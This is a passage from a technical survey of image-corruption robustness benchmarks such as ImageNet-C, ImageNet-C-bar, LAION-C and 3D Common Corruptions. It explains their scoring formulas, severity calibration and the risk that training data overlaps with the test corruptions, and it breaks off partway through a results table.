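Oei and colleagues checked their thresholds with a small user study of five corruption types. Participants saw a clean frame and three corrupted versions, with SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the one that looked reasonably corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still close to the original. They picked the benchmark's chosen level in 87% of 140 comparisons. This supports the choice among three widely spaced strengths of the same corruption, but participants never compared blur with noise, so the study did not test whether an SSIM of 0.7 for one is equivalent to 0.2 for the other.

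Two corruptions with the same SSIM can differ enormously in difficulty, because SSIM measures how much the picture changes without regard to the information the model uses. SEA-RAFT, one of the models tested on RobustSpring, estimates how far each point in the picture moves between frames. Defocus blur and rain both have an SSIM of 0.70, but blur changed SEA-RAFT's estimates by an average of 0.20 pixels and rain changed them by 16.73. A blurred car is still in the same place, so the model can follow it, but rain adds thousands of streaks with their own motion.

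### Checking strengths with people

Neither an SSIM threshold nor a severity level guarantees that a corrupted image still fits its label. An image with an SSIM of 0.2 may be easy to recognise, as RobustSpring's noisy frames are, while one with a higher SSIM may have lost the one detail that identifies the object. Asking people what they see in the corrupted images checks this directly.

Shen and colleagues did this with 7,718 participants recruited online. As in Geirhos and colleagues' laboratory study, each picture appeared for a fifth of a second and the participant chose one of 16 broad categories. No participant saw the same original twice, even with a different corruption. The researchers collected about 70,000 answers for corrupted pictures, covering 14 corruption types, and 50,000 for clean ones.

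Instead of five fixed severities, they drew settings at random from the full range of each corruption and measured the visible change in each picture. For this they used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the visual information in the original remains. They define the amount of visual change as

$$v=\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF})$$

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that nothing is left. They then plotted accuracy against $v$ and used the area under the curve as the score, which gives every degree of visual change equal weight. ImageNet-C covers only a small part of this range. In the wider test, the gap between people and networks was larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested. No network matched people over the whole range, although a few did slightly better at particular levels of corruption.

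A curve of human accuracy also shows how strong a corruption can be while the label is still recoverable. Human failure is weaker evidence than human success, because some people might succeed with more time. The 16 categories are also much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Noise may destroy the difference between two kinds of terrier long before it hides the dog, so human results that justify a severity for the label "dog" may not justify it for "Norfolk terrier".

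VIF is also limited to changes in pixel values, so it cannot measure corruptions that move parts of the picture, such as ImageNet-C's elastic transformation.

### Corruption error and mCE

To score a model on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich first add up its error rates at the five severities of one corruption. They divide the sum by AlexNet's, since some corruptions are much harder than others. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the *corruption error* is

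$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruption types, normally written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

An accurate model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second measure, which counts only the errors added by the corruption:

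$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The average over the 15 types is the *relative mCE*.

Here is an invented example for one corruption:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error, % | 24 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 250 |
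| AlexNet's error, % | 43.5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |

The corruption error is 250/395, or 63%. To get the relative corruption error, we subtract five times each network's clean error from its sum. This reduces the model's 250 to 130 and AlexNet's 395 to 177.5, giving 130/177.5, or 73%.

Severity 5 has a large effect on both results. Without it, the corruption error falls to 170/300, or 57%, and the relative corruption error falls to 74/126, or 59%. AlexNet is already wrong 90% of the time at severity 4, so its error can rise only a little more at severity 5, while the model's error rises another 20 points. If people cannot recognise the severity-5 pictures either, most of the difference between 59% and 73% comes from images that should not be in the test.

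### Did newer networks become more robust?

The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about progress between 2012 and 2019. The table shows Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. "BN" is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training.

| Network | Clean error, % | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
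| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 + BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 does clearly better than AlexNet on mCE (76.7 against 100) but slightly worse on relative mCE (105 against 100). Similarly, VGG-19 with batch normalisation does better than ResNet-18 on mCE but worse on relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from the relative scores that robustness itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the gains in mCE mostly reflect better accuracy on clean pictures.

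The disagreement is easier to follow in raw error rates, which can be recovered from the scores because Hendrycks and Dietterich publish AlexNet's average error for each corruption. Averaged over all 15 corruption types, AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% to about 79%, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy, 37 points to AlexNet's 35, but it started at 76.1% and AlexNet at 56.5%. ResNet-50 therefore keeps 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet 37%, which makes ResNet-50 much more robust by this third measure.

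Relative mCE is therefore a poor way to compare networks with very different clean accuracy, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, which are almost 20 points apart. A program that guesses at random would get a perfect score of 0, because corruption cannot lower its accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, also measure robustness as a drop in accuracy, but note that such a comparison requires models with similar clean accuracy.

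VGG-19 with batch normalisation and DenseNet-121 are a better pair to compare, with clean errors of 25.8% and 25.6%. DenseNet-121 scores lower, and so better, on both measures: 73.4 against 81.6, and 92.8 against 111.1. The claim that robustness had stalled is therefore hard to support from ImageNet-C, but there is much stronger evidence that some designs are more robust than others of equal accuracy.

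### AlexNet as the divisor

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" as the divisor, even one that is always wrong. Any baseline puts the errors on a common scale, but the choice affects how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so one percentage point of error under brightness adds about 1.6 times as much to mCE as one point under impulse noise.

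That is enough to reverse a ranking. Consider two invented models and only these two corruptions:

| | Brightness error, % | Impulse noise error, % | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 80 | 55.0 | 69.9 |
| Model B | 38 | 70 | 54.0 | 71.5 |

Model B makes fewer errors in total, but model A scores better when their errors are divided by AlexNet's. Both calculations nominally give the two corruptions equal weight.

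The effect is stronger in relative mCE because the divisor is smaller. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, but it raises the error of SqueezeNet, a compact network, by about 39 points, which gives SqueezeNet a relative corruption error of 229 for JPEG. Excluding JPEG would lower SqueezeNet's relative mCE from 118 to about 110.

Kar and colleagues kept AlexNet as the divisor when they applied their 3D corruptions to ImageNet. That makes their scores look familiar, but it also means that an old network's particular weaknesses decide how much each new corruption counts. A human baseline would have a clearer meaning. Shen and colleagues point out that one could put human error rates into the formula for corruption error, but the result would not show whether a model beats people at some strengths and loses at others. They propose a separate index:

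$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}$$

$A^h$ is the area under the human accuracy curve, and $A^{h>m}$ is the area between the two curves where people are more accurate than the model. If people average 70% over the whole range and their lead averages 14 points, the index is $1 - 14/70 = 0.8$. The index does not rise where the model is ahead, so good results on mild corruption cannot make up for bad results on strong corruption. A second index measures the model's lead.

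### Equal weights

ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruption types equal weight, even though some of them test similar things. A network that copes well with Gaussian noise, for example, will often cope with shot noise too. Laugros and colleagues say that two corruptions *overlap* when training a network on either one also makes it more robust to the other. They measured the overlap among 40 corruptions and sorted them into six categories. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different ones.

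ImageNet-C puts brightness and contrast in separate families, but Laugros and colleagues found that changes to the two belong together.

They then tested whether balance among the categories matters. They generated 1,000 benchmarks with two corruptions from each of the six categories, then gradually unbalanced them by swapping corruptions. For each version, they measured how well the models' average loss of accuracy correlated with their losses on five test sets that differ from ImageNet but contain no programmed corruptions, such as photographs of objects from unusual angles. The average correlation was 0.740 for the balanced benchmarks. It fell only moderately, to 0.680, for the most unbalanced ones, which had seven corruptions from one category and one from each of the others.

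Merging similar corruptions completely also has a drawback. Shen and colleagues found that people are about equally robust to different kinds of noise, while networks respond to them differently. Treating all noise as one corruption would hide those differences. A sensible compromise is to average within each category, then across categories, and still publish the result for every corruption type. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance their benchmark and suggest that a weighting scheme would improve it.

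### Averages and worst cases

A plain average can also depend heavily on a few extreme results. Oei and colleagues tested nine models that estimate image motion, and FlowNet2 ranked eighth by average score but third by median. It did well on most corruptions, but its average is dominated by rain and snow, which changed its estimates by 64 and 40 pixels. The median is more informative for someone who needs a model for indoor use, while the average understates the problem for a car that has to drive in rain.

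Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, use the worst result instead. They study semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a category such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. The standard score is mean intersection over union (mIoU): for each category, the overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the categories. Their measure for a model $f$ is the lowest mIoU under any of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions:

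$$\mathrm{GAM}_3(f)=\min_{c}\ \mathrm{mIoU}(f,c)$$

The 3 refers to severity 3. They use only this level because they consider severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. They found that the worst-case score predicted performance in real bad weather slightly better than the average did. They conclude that researchers can use either score, because the two were very highly correlated.

The 2019 classification results fit that conclusion. Converting the scores back into error rates shows that impulse noise was the hardest corruption for all seven networks with published results for each corruption type. Their error rates on impulse noise ranged from about 77% for ResNet-50 to 97% for SqueezeNet, and ranking the networks by these rates alone gives almost the same order as mCE.

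For those seven networks, a worst-case score would test only impulse noise, and leaving out the other 14 corruptions would not change it. Impulse noise is the hardest type partly because of the strengths Hendrycks and Dietterich chose for it. With weaker impulse noise or stronger snow, a different corruption would decide the score. A worst-case score can reveal one serious weakness in a model that an average would hide, but it depends even more than an average on setting the strengths well.

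## When the test corruptions are no longer new to the model

ImageNet-C is meant to test how a model responds to defects it has never seen. People handle new defects well and, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, have no trouble with a new Instagram filter. If a model has trained on thousands of blurred pictures, its accuracy on blurred pictures is still worth knowing, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar defect. Two models with the same score may therefore respond very differently to a new defect.

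Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask researchers who do it anyway to say so clearly. They allow almost everything else, including ordinary *data augmentation* (training on altered copies of the pictures, such as cropped or mirrored ones), training on other distortions such as uniform noise, and training on additional datasets.

This rule is hard to enforce. Uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise, so a researcher can obey the rule and still train on something very close to a test corruption. An additional dataset may contain foggy or blurred photographs, and nobody can look through hundreds of millions of images to find them. Researchers also have an incentive to raise the score. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 papers from 2018 to 2023 that measured an additional property,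 such as robustness or fairness, alongside performance on the main task. In 62 of the papers, the researchers also tried to improve their score on that property.

### Does training on one corruption help with another?

Early evidence suggested that robustness to one corruption does not carry over to others, which would mean that only exact copies of the test corruptions in the training data are a problem. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight distortions at once and left out one kind of noise. The networks did well on all eight but correctly classified only 11% to 14% of the images with the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

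A year later, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici found almost the opposite in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). They trained small networks to sort ImageNet pictures into five groups of animals, and measured robustness as accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones. An ordinary network scored 0.79 under salt-and-pepper noise. Training on that noise raised the score to 0.99, but training on Gaussian noise instead raised it to 0.98, 95% of that gain.

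The share of the gain that carries over can serve as a score for how much two corruptions overlap. Let $R_a^b$ be the robustness to corruption $b$ of a network trained on corruption $a$, and let $R_0^b$ be that of an ordinary network. Averaging the shares in the two directions gives

$$\text{overlap}(a,b)=\frac12\left(\frac{R_a^b-R_0^b}{R_b^b-R_0^b}+\frac{R_b^a-R_0^a}{R_a^a-R_0^a}\right)$$

A value of 0 means that neither kind of training helps with the other corruption, and 1 means that each is as good as training on the corruption itself. For defocus and motion blur, the overlap is 0.79:

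| Training | Robustness to defocus blur | Robustness to motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Motion blur | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Laugros and colleagues found such overlap only among types of noise and among types of blur, so they kept one corruption of each kind for their own benchmark. Their easy five-way task may exaggerate the overlap, since Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training on one kind of blur helped with only some of the others.

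The strength of the noise may explain part of the disagreement. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) also trained networks on noise, and they point out in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues also cut the contrast of the pictures to 30% before adding uniform noise, which left less of the picture visible. Laugros and colleagues stopped increasing the strength of each corruption when people began to find it visually disturbing.

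Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. They tuned the strength of the noise, choosing from nine values based on ImageNet-C's own noise levels. This simple method beat almost every earlier one on ImageNet-C.

Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so part of this success comes from training on a corruption used in the test. Rusak and colleagues reply that their results were equivalent on the corruptions other than noise, and those are the results to judge the method by. They also trained a second network to generate the noise that most increased the classifier's errors, while training the classifier to resist it. When this network produced small patterns instead of independent specks, accuracy on snow improved. They note that the generated patterns look like ImageNet-C's snow.

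### Similar corruptions and ImageNet-C-bar

Resemblance of this kind can raise a score even when researchers remove every test corruption from the training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained networks on pictures made by overlaying several shifted or otherwise distorted copies of a photograph. None of the pictures contained motion blur, but overlapping copies look blurred, and these networks did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than the ordinary network.

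To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues passed clean and altered pictures through a trained classifier and recorded the signals in its last hidden layer. If $\hat f(x)$ stands for these signals, the average change describes an alteration $t$:

$$f(t)=E_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

Two alterations are similar if they change the signals in similar ways, even if the programs that produce them have nothing in common. For each training recipe, Mintun and colleagues drew a set $A$ of 100,000 random alterations and found the one closest to the test corruption:

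$$d=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-E_c[f(c)]\right\|$$

Here $E_c[f(c)]$ is the average effect of the corruption. The comparison covered 512 recipes, one for each combination of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, recipes that more closely matched the corruption tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The measure worked poorly for brightness.

The comparison uses the closest match instead of the average because a network needs very few relevant examples to learn to handle a corruption. In one experiment, networks trained on different mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur were tested on impulse noise. Their error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the training pictures fell almost to zero.

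If some of the progress on ImageNet-C came from training on pictures that resemble its corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither ImageNet-C nor the training pictures. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They programmed 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour changes, noise and obstructions, and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C by their measure. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They chose the ten before seeing how any of the augmentation methods performed.

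The table shows their results for ResNet-50. "Gain" is the reduction in error compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Training method | Extra training pictures | Error on ImageNet-C, % | Error on ImageNet-C-bar, % | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | alterations chosen to improve clean accuracy | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
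| Stylized-ImageNet | photographs redrawn in other visual styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | blends of several simple alterations | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Rusak and colleagues' learned noise | noise invented by a second network | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | pictures altered inside another network | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
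| DeepAugment with AugMix | both | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method helped on both ImageNet-C and the new test, ImageNet-C-bar, but helped less on the new one. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix's gain was 60% as large as on ImageNet-C, while Patch Gaussian's was about an eighth as large. AugMix is therefore the better choice when nobody can predict a camera's defects.

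Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as their design or larger training sets. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did worse by about one percentage point or less, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

Some of the remaining gains also come from new corruptions that resemble old ones. One of the ten new corruptions, blue sample noise, scatters dark specks over the picture and is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise. Rusak and colleagues' method cut the error on it from 68.6% to 35.8%. On the other nine, the method's average error is 55.9%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training, so nearly all of its advantage disappears. The training clearly helped with two of the nine, both regular wave patterns, but increased the error on most of the others, including a checkerboard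 that hides parts of the picture.

Mintun and colleagues recommend treating the corruptions as a small dataset. Augmentation methods typically combine about ten basic alterations, and ImageNet-C has only 15 test corruptions, so it's easy to accidentally tune a method to the test. Researchers could avoid this by developing a method on one group of corruptions and testing it once on a dissimilar group. Mintun and colleagues consider ImageNet-C's own tuning corruptions too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

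### Models trained on images from the web

The problem is larger for models that learn from images collected automatically from the web. Researchers who train on ImageNet know which augmentations they applied, but web collections already contain photographs with every common defect. If Mintun and colleagues' mixing experiment is a guide, a small share of such photographs may be enough to make the test corruptions familiar to the model.

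Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C has lost its meaning for such models. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar-looking pictures. They also used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal signals. ImageNet-C's distance from LAION was about 40, while that of their own benchmark, LAION-C, was about 70.

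The search is good evidence that models were trained on pictures with such defects, but not of how common those pictures were. The distances are harder to interpret because a more destructive corruption moves pictures further from any collection of ordinary photographs. A larger distance may therefore partly reflect how severe the corruption is rather than how new it is to the model.

Scores on ImageNet-C have risen. ResNet-50 got about 39% of the corrupted pictures right in 2019. Li and colleagues later assembled 40 models that each got at least 60% right on the full 1,000 categories. These scores alone don't show whether the models have better general vision or are familiar with the corruptions.

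*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared two models of the same design that learned to match images with captions, one trained on 400 million real images and the other on 371 million generated images. The model trained on generated images was much more vulnerable to common corruptions, as were the other models of that kind in the study. One possible explanation is that generated images contain fewer of the defects found in real photographs. However, the same model was also less accurate on clean ImageNet pictures (55%, against 68% for the model trained on real images), so it may have learned less about the objects too.

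LAION-C uses six distortions that Li and colleagues designed to be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures, which they sorted into 16 broad categories. The last two columns of the table give average accuracy over the five levels. Each model score is the highest for that distortion among the 18 models with published per-distortion scores, out of the 58 vision models and two general AI systems in the study.

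| Distortion | Effect | Change from level 1 to 5 | Best person, % | Best model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces small tiles with other photographs of matching colour | tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short coloured strokes | 224 to 60 columns | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | shifts random blocks sideways and separates the colours | 4 to 20 blocks | 78.7 | 78.2 |
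| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | covers it with small pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces | 35.7 | 53.4 |

For the human results, 19 students each viewed 600 distorted pictures in a dark laboratory. Each picture stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment. The student then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Students earned a bonus for each block of pictures in which they did well.

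The best model overall, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, averaged 67.5%, while the average person got 47.0%. The 55.2% that Li and colleagues give for the "best human observer" combines the best result on each distortion, rather than being one person's score. Each student saw only two distortions, so about six people contributed to each result. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general AI systems from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

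Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions. The averages support this, but the models' lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three, EVA-G averages 57.7%, compared with 64.0% for the best human results.

Li and colleagues suggest that the lead on covered pictures could also come from training, specifically from *masked image modelling*, in which a model learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. If they are right, stickers and shapes are not entirely new to these models, just as motion blur was not entirely new to Mintun and colleagues' networks after training on overlapping copies of a photograph. The results only partly fit this explanation. BEiT v2, another model trained this way, reached 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

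At the highest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think models still get some of these pictures right by using the background, such as the water around a boat. A correct answer reached this way is poor evidence that a model would recognise the boat somewhere else.

People and models also fail on different pictures. To measure this, Li and colleagues compared how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

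$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, they would agree on 52% of the pictures by chance. Agreement on 66% would give a κ of 0.29. On LAION-C, κ between models and people was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, about the same as for older models.

Li and colleagues checked that the distorted pictures still contain enough information by training one large model on more than 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. At the highest level it still reached only 47.7% on mosaics and 14.3% on stickers, so some of those pictures may be impossible to classify. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of starting scores for stickers and geometric shapes.)

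ImageNet-C can still be used to compare models. Across the 40 models, its rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so the two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about five times out of six. LAION-C is most useful for the remaining pairs, and for checking whether an improvement extends beyond familiar defects. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C, but the files are public, so a future dataset collected from the web could include them.

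### When a model can adapt to the corruption

The rule against training on the test corruptions can also make a model look less robust than it would be in use. ImageNet-C tests the model on each picture as if it had never encountered the defect before. But a factory camera with a scratched lens, or a hospital scanner with a particular kind of noise, produces the same defect in every image, so a model could use the first images to adjust to the rest.

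Networks with batch normalisation offer a simple way to do this. During training, such a network stores the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of its internal signals. In use, it rescales each signal $z$ with the stored values:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a signal has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clean pictures. A value of 14 becomes $(14-10)/4=1$, which is above average. If fog lowers the mean to 6 and the standard deviation to 2, the same object produces a value of 8. With the stored mean and standard deviation from clean pictures, that value becomes $(8-10)/4=-0.5$ and looks below average. If the network recomputes them from a batch of foggy pictures, the value becomes $(8-6)/2=1$ again. This requires no labels and leaves the learned weights unchanged.

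Mintun and colleagues cite evidence that this adjustment can reduce errors on corrupted pictures. They also repeated their similarity experiment, but used the altered pictures only to recompute the stored values, not to train the networks. Error still tended to be lower when the alterations more closely matched the test corruption. Some of the benefit of training on similar pictures may therefore be available without training on them.

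The adjustment suits ImageNet-C unusually well because the benchmark has 50,000 images for each corruption at each severity, drawn evenly from all categories. The recomputed values therefore reflect little besides the corruption. A car that drives into fog has only a few foggy images at first, mostly of the same road, so values recomputed from them could reflect the road as well as the fog. The adjustment also can't be applied to many newer models, including most vision transformers, because they normalise each image separately and have no stored values to replace.

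A score with adaptation is therefore the better guide for a factory camera or a scanner with a constant defect. A car or robot has to cope with the first bad image, so the ordinary score is more useful there. Researchers who use adaptation should report both scores, along with the number of corrupted images the model saw before it was tested.

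## Corruptions built from scene depth, optics and sensors

Physically grounded corruptions require information beyond pixel values, such as the distance to each object, the shape of a lens's blur, or the amount of noise a sensor adds. Benchmarks that use distances are designed for *spatial coherence*, meaning that a corruption is consistent with the layout of the scene.

Researchers often call such corruptions realistic, which can mean three things: the corruption looks right to a person, it follows a physical model of the effect, or it makes models fail on the same images, and by as much, as the real condition would. The third matters most for a benchmark, because a benchmark is meant to predict failures, but it is also the hardest to check. A corruption can look right and follow correct physics without reproducing the errors that the real condition causes. Looking right and following correct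 physics are also separate properties. Fog can look convincing without following a physical model, and a correct formula can produce unconvincing fog if the distances are wrong.

### Geometry from a depth map or a mesh

Kar and colleagues' benchmark 3D Common Corruptions, which they matched to ImageNet-C's severities using SSIM, contains 20 corruptions. Most start from a photograph and a *depth map*, which records the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Others need a *mesh*, a 3D model of the whole scene built from small flat surfaces. Three in the noise group use no geometry.

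To imitate a lens that is focused at one distance, the program sorts the pixels into layers by depth and keeps the nearest or farthest part of the scene sharp. It blurs each remaining layer according to its distance from the part in focus, then blends the layers back into one picture. In a real lens, the diameter of the blur disc is approximately

$$c\approx\frac{f^2}{N}\left|\frac1s-\frac1d\right|$$

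Here $f$ is the focal length, $N$ is the f-number (smaller for a wider opening), $s$ is the distance in focus and $d$ is the distance of the object. With a 50 mm lens at f/2 focused at 2 m, each point on an object 4 m away blurs into a disc about 0.31 mm wide on the sensor, and each point on a mountain on the horizon blurs into one about 0.63 mm wide. Shrinking the picture from a 36 mm wide sensor to 224 pixels across makes these discs about 2 and 4 pixels wide. ImageNet-C's mildest defocus blur uses a disc 7 pixels wide and applies it to the whole image, including the object in focus.

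To create motion blur, the program uses the depth map to turn the photograph into a cloud of coloured points in space, chooses a path for the camera, and renders the view from several positions along that path. Moving the camera exposes parts of the background that the photograph didn't show, so an inpainting network fills these gaps with plausible content. The program then combines the views into one blurred picture.

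This method smears nearby objects more than distant ones. If a camera with a focal length of 250 pixels slides 2 cm sideways during the exposure, an object 1 m away smears over 5 pixels and an object 10 m away over half a pixel. ImageNet-C gives both the same streak. That is a fair approximation when the camera only rotates, because rotation smears near and far objects alike, but it is wrong when the camera moves past them.

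Adding new lighting to a scene requires a mesh, because the software has to calculate where light and shadows fall. Kar and colleagues used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to place one lamp at the camera for a flash, one outside the camera's view to cast shadows, or several lamps in different places.

They also used meshes to hide one object behind another. The program moves the camera until, for example, a plant blocks part of a fridge, whereas earlier tests usually covered an object with a blank patch. It measures occlusion as the share of the object's pixels that are hidden. In a test of two models that outline and name the objects in a room, the results depended on the object. Predictions for the fridge held up until half of it was hidden, while those for a couch got steadily worse in one of the models.

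Moving the camera changes what the picture shows, so the original labels no longer fit. The program has to render new labels with each new view, which requires a mesh with every surface labeled. Camera movements are therefore not corruptions in the strict sense. They are a useful test, but they cannot be applied to an ordinary collection of photographs.

### Fog that thickens with distance

For fog, Kar and colleagues use a standard optical model:

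$$I=Rt+A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

$R$ is the clean pixel value, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $I$ is the resulting foggy value. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the object's distance $d$ increases, at a rate set by $\beta$, which is higher in thicker fog.

If fog has a brightness of 0.9 and $\beta=0.05$ per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 60 m, the transmission at 10 m is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. A dark pixel with a value of 0.2 then becomes $0.2\times0.61+0.9\times0.39$, or about 0.48. At 50 m the transmission is 0.08 and the same pixel becomes 0.84. The table adds a brighter pixel to show how contrast disappears.

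| Distance | Transmission | Dark pixel (0.2) | Brighter pixel (0.6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 m | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 25 m | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 50 m | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 100 m | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | less than 0.01 |

Uniform haze has the same transmission everywhere. If the transmission is 0.61, the dark pixel becomes 0.48 whether it belongs to a fence or a hill. This is a much easier problem, because every pixel has been multiplied by 0.61 and increased by 0.35, and a program can reverse that calculation to recover almost the whole picture. No single correction works for fog that depends on distance, and beyond 100 m there is almost nothing left to recover. ImageNet-C's cloud pattern lies between the two, since it varies across the picture but not with distance.

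The formula assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and has one brightness. The brightness assumption fails at night, when each headlight makes its own glow. The formula also describes amounts of light, which are not proportional to the values in an ordinary image file. If we convert the stored values to light, apply the fog and convert back, the dark pixel at 10 m becomes 0.61 instead of 0.48. A program that applies the formula directly to stored values therefore makes the nearby scene too dark.

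### Do 3D corruptions reveal different failures?

Kar and colleagues mainly tested networks that estimate depth or *surface normals*, the directions that visible surfaces face. They measured how well a network's errors under one corruption predicted its errors under another. The average correlation was 0.32 between two 2D corruptions, 0.28 between two 3D corruptions, and 0.30 between one of each. The 3D corruptions therefore don't just repeat the 2D ones. But 0.30 is hardly lower than 0.32, so adding a 3D corruption to a benchmark gave about as much new information as adding another 2D corruption.

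Training results give clearer evidence. The table shows errors for one network design that estimates surface normals. They are multiplied by 100, except in the last column, which gives an angular error on ordinary photographs from the OASIS collection.

| Corruptions in training | 2D corruptions | 3D corruptions | Focus blur from After Effects | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
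| 2D | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
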